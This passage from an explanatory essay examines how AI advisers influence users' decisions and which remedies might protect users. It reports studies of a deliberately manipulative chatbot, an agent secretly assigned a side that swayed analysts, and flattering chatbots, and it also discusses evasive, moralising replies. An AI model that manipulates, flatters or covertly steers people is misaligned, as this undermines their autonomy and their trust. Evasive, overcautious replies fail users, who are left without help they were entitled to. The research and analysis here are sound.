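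The design came partly from interviews with 12 people who tried an early version. They read short labels attached to the messages but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic up to that point, because it contained too much information. The researchers also made the chatbot subtler, because the early one was so pushy that people didn't need a warning.

The 78% probably overstates what such labels would achieve in an ordinary app. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how often the labels would make people distrust honest advice, a risk the researchers mention. The researchers also compared the labels with no warning at all, and a single line saying that the adviser had a hidden aim might have worked nearly as well. In practice, the company running the chatbot would have to show the warnings, and it would have little reason to do so if it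 profits from manipulation.

Another remedy is to ask for the user's view before giving advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people chose which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People were less likely to follow bad suggestions with these designs than when they were just shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that chose interfaces by users' ratings would probably drop the most protective ones.

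After studying analysts who worked with an AI agent, Herdağdelen and colleagues proposed that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own. For today's agents this is still only a proposal, and it might help less than hoped, since analysts who had already taken a position often gave it up when the agent disagreed. An assistant might also have to withhold its preference for a while, or help the user test their view before offering another.

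Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest presenting the best case for each option, which OpenAI already asks its models to do on contested topics. The debate experiments come closest to testing this. People in them heard both sides and judged more accurately, but the questions had right answers. Accuracy can't measure success when both options are defensible, as they were for the analysts. A researcher could instead check whether the agent's preferred option still predicts what people choose. If the coin flips no longer predicted the analysts' decisions, the analysts would be making more of those decisions themselves.

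### When is it reasonable to let an AI decide?

All these remedies take time, and some people would rather have an answer. A traveller who asks for any decent hotel near the station doesn't want to explain their travel preferences first. Anthropic distinguishes someone who asks whether to send a message now from someone who delegates every decision. Askell and Carlsmith add that a person who wants a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. They also list moralising, needless questions and condescension about people's ability to decide among the faults Claude should avoid.

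An assistant also steers people when it withholds a straight answer for their own good. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI wants the assistant to say that only the user can decide and to ask what has changed, and it treats a plain "yes" as overstepping. That seems right for a first message with so little information, but a user who has described the relationship at length and asks for a frank opinion might fairly call the same reply evasive.

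The opposing argument is that people often can't tell when deference is reasonable. Askell and Carlsmith compare healthy trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, where the source is reliable and people have good reason to think so. In several experiments, people's trust did not match the AI's reliability. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called a flattering chatbot objective, and many of the analysts overlooked how much the agent had influenced them.

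Asking what a person would endorse on reflection doesn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant may have influenced that reflection, as Charlie's therapy chatbot could have. It also requires a judgement about what is in the user's genuine interest, and that judgement usually comes from a model trained by a company that earns money when people rely on it.

Deferring seems most reasonable when people know which decision they are handing over and will find out if it goes badly. A hotel booking meets both conditions, provided the assistant reports failures. The analysts didn't know that the agent had been assigned a side, and many would probably have objected, so the agent's influence would fail Askell and Carlsmith's test for manipulation even though its arguments were honest. Deferring to advice about a marriage is harder to justify because nobody learns how the other choice would have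 turned out.

That doesn't make it wrong to ask an AI about a marriage, since people also ask friends who are no more reliable. But they usually know their friends' biases, and a friend doesn't advise millions of other couples. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views partly because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike.
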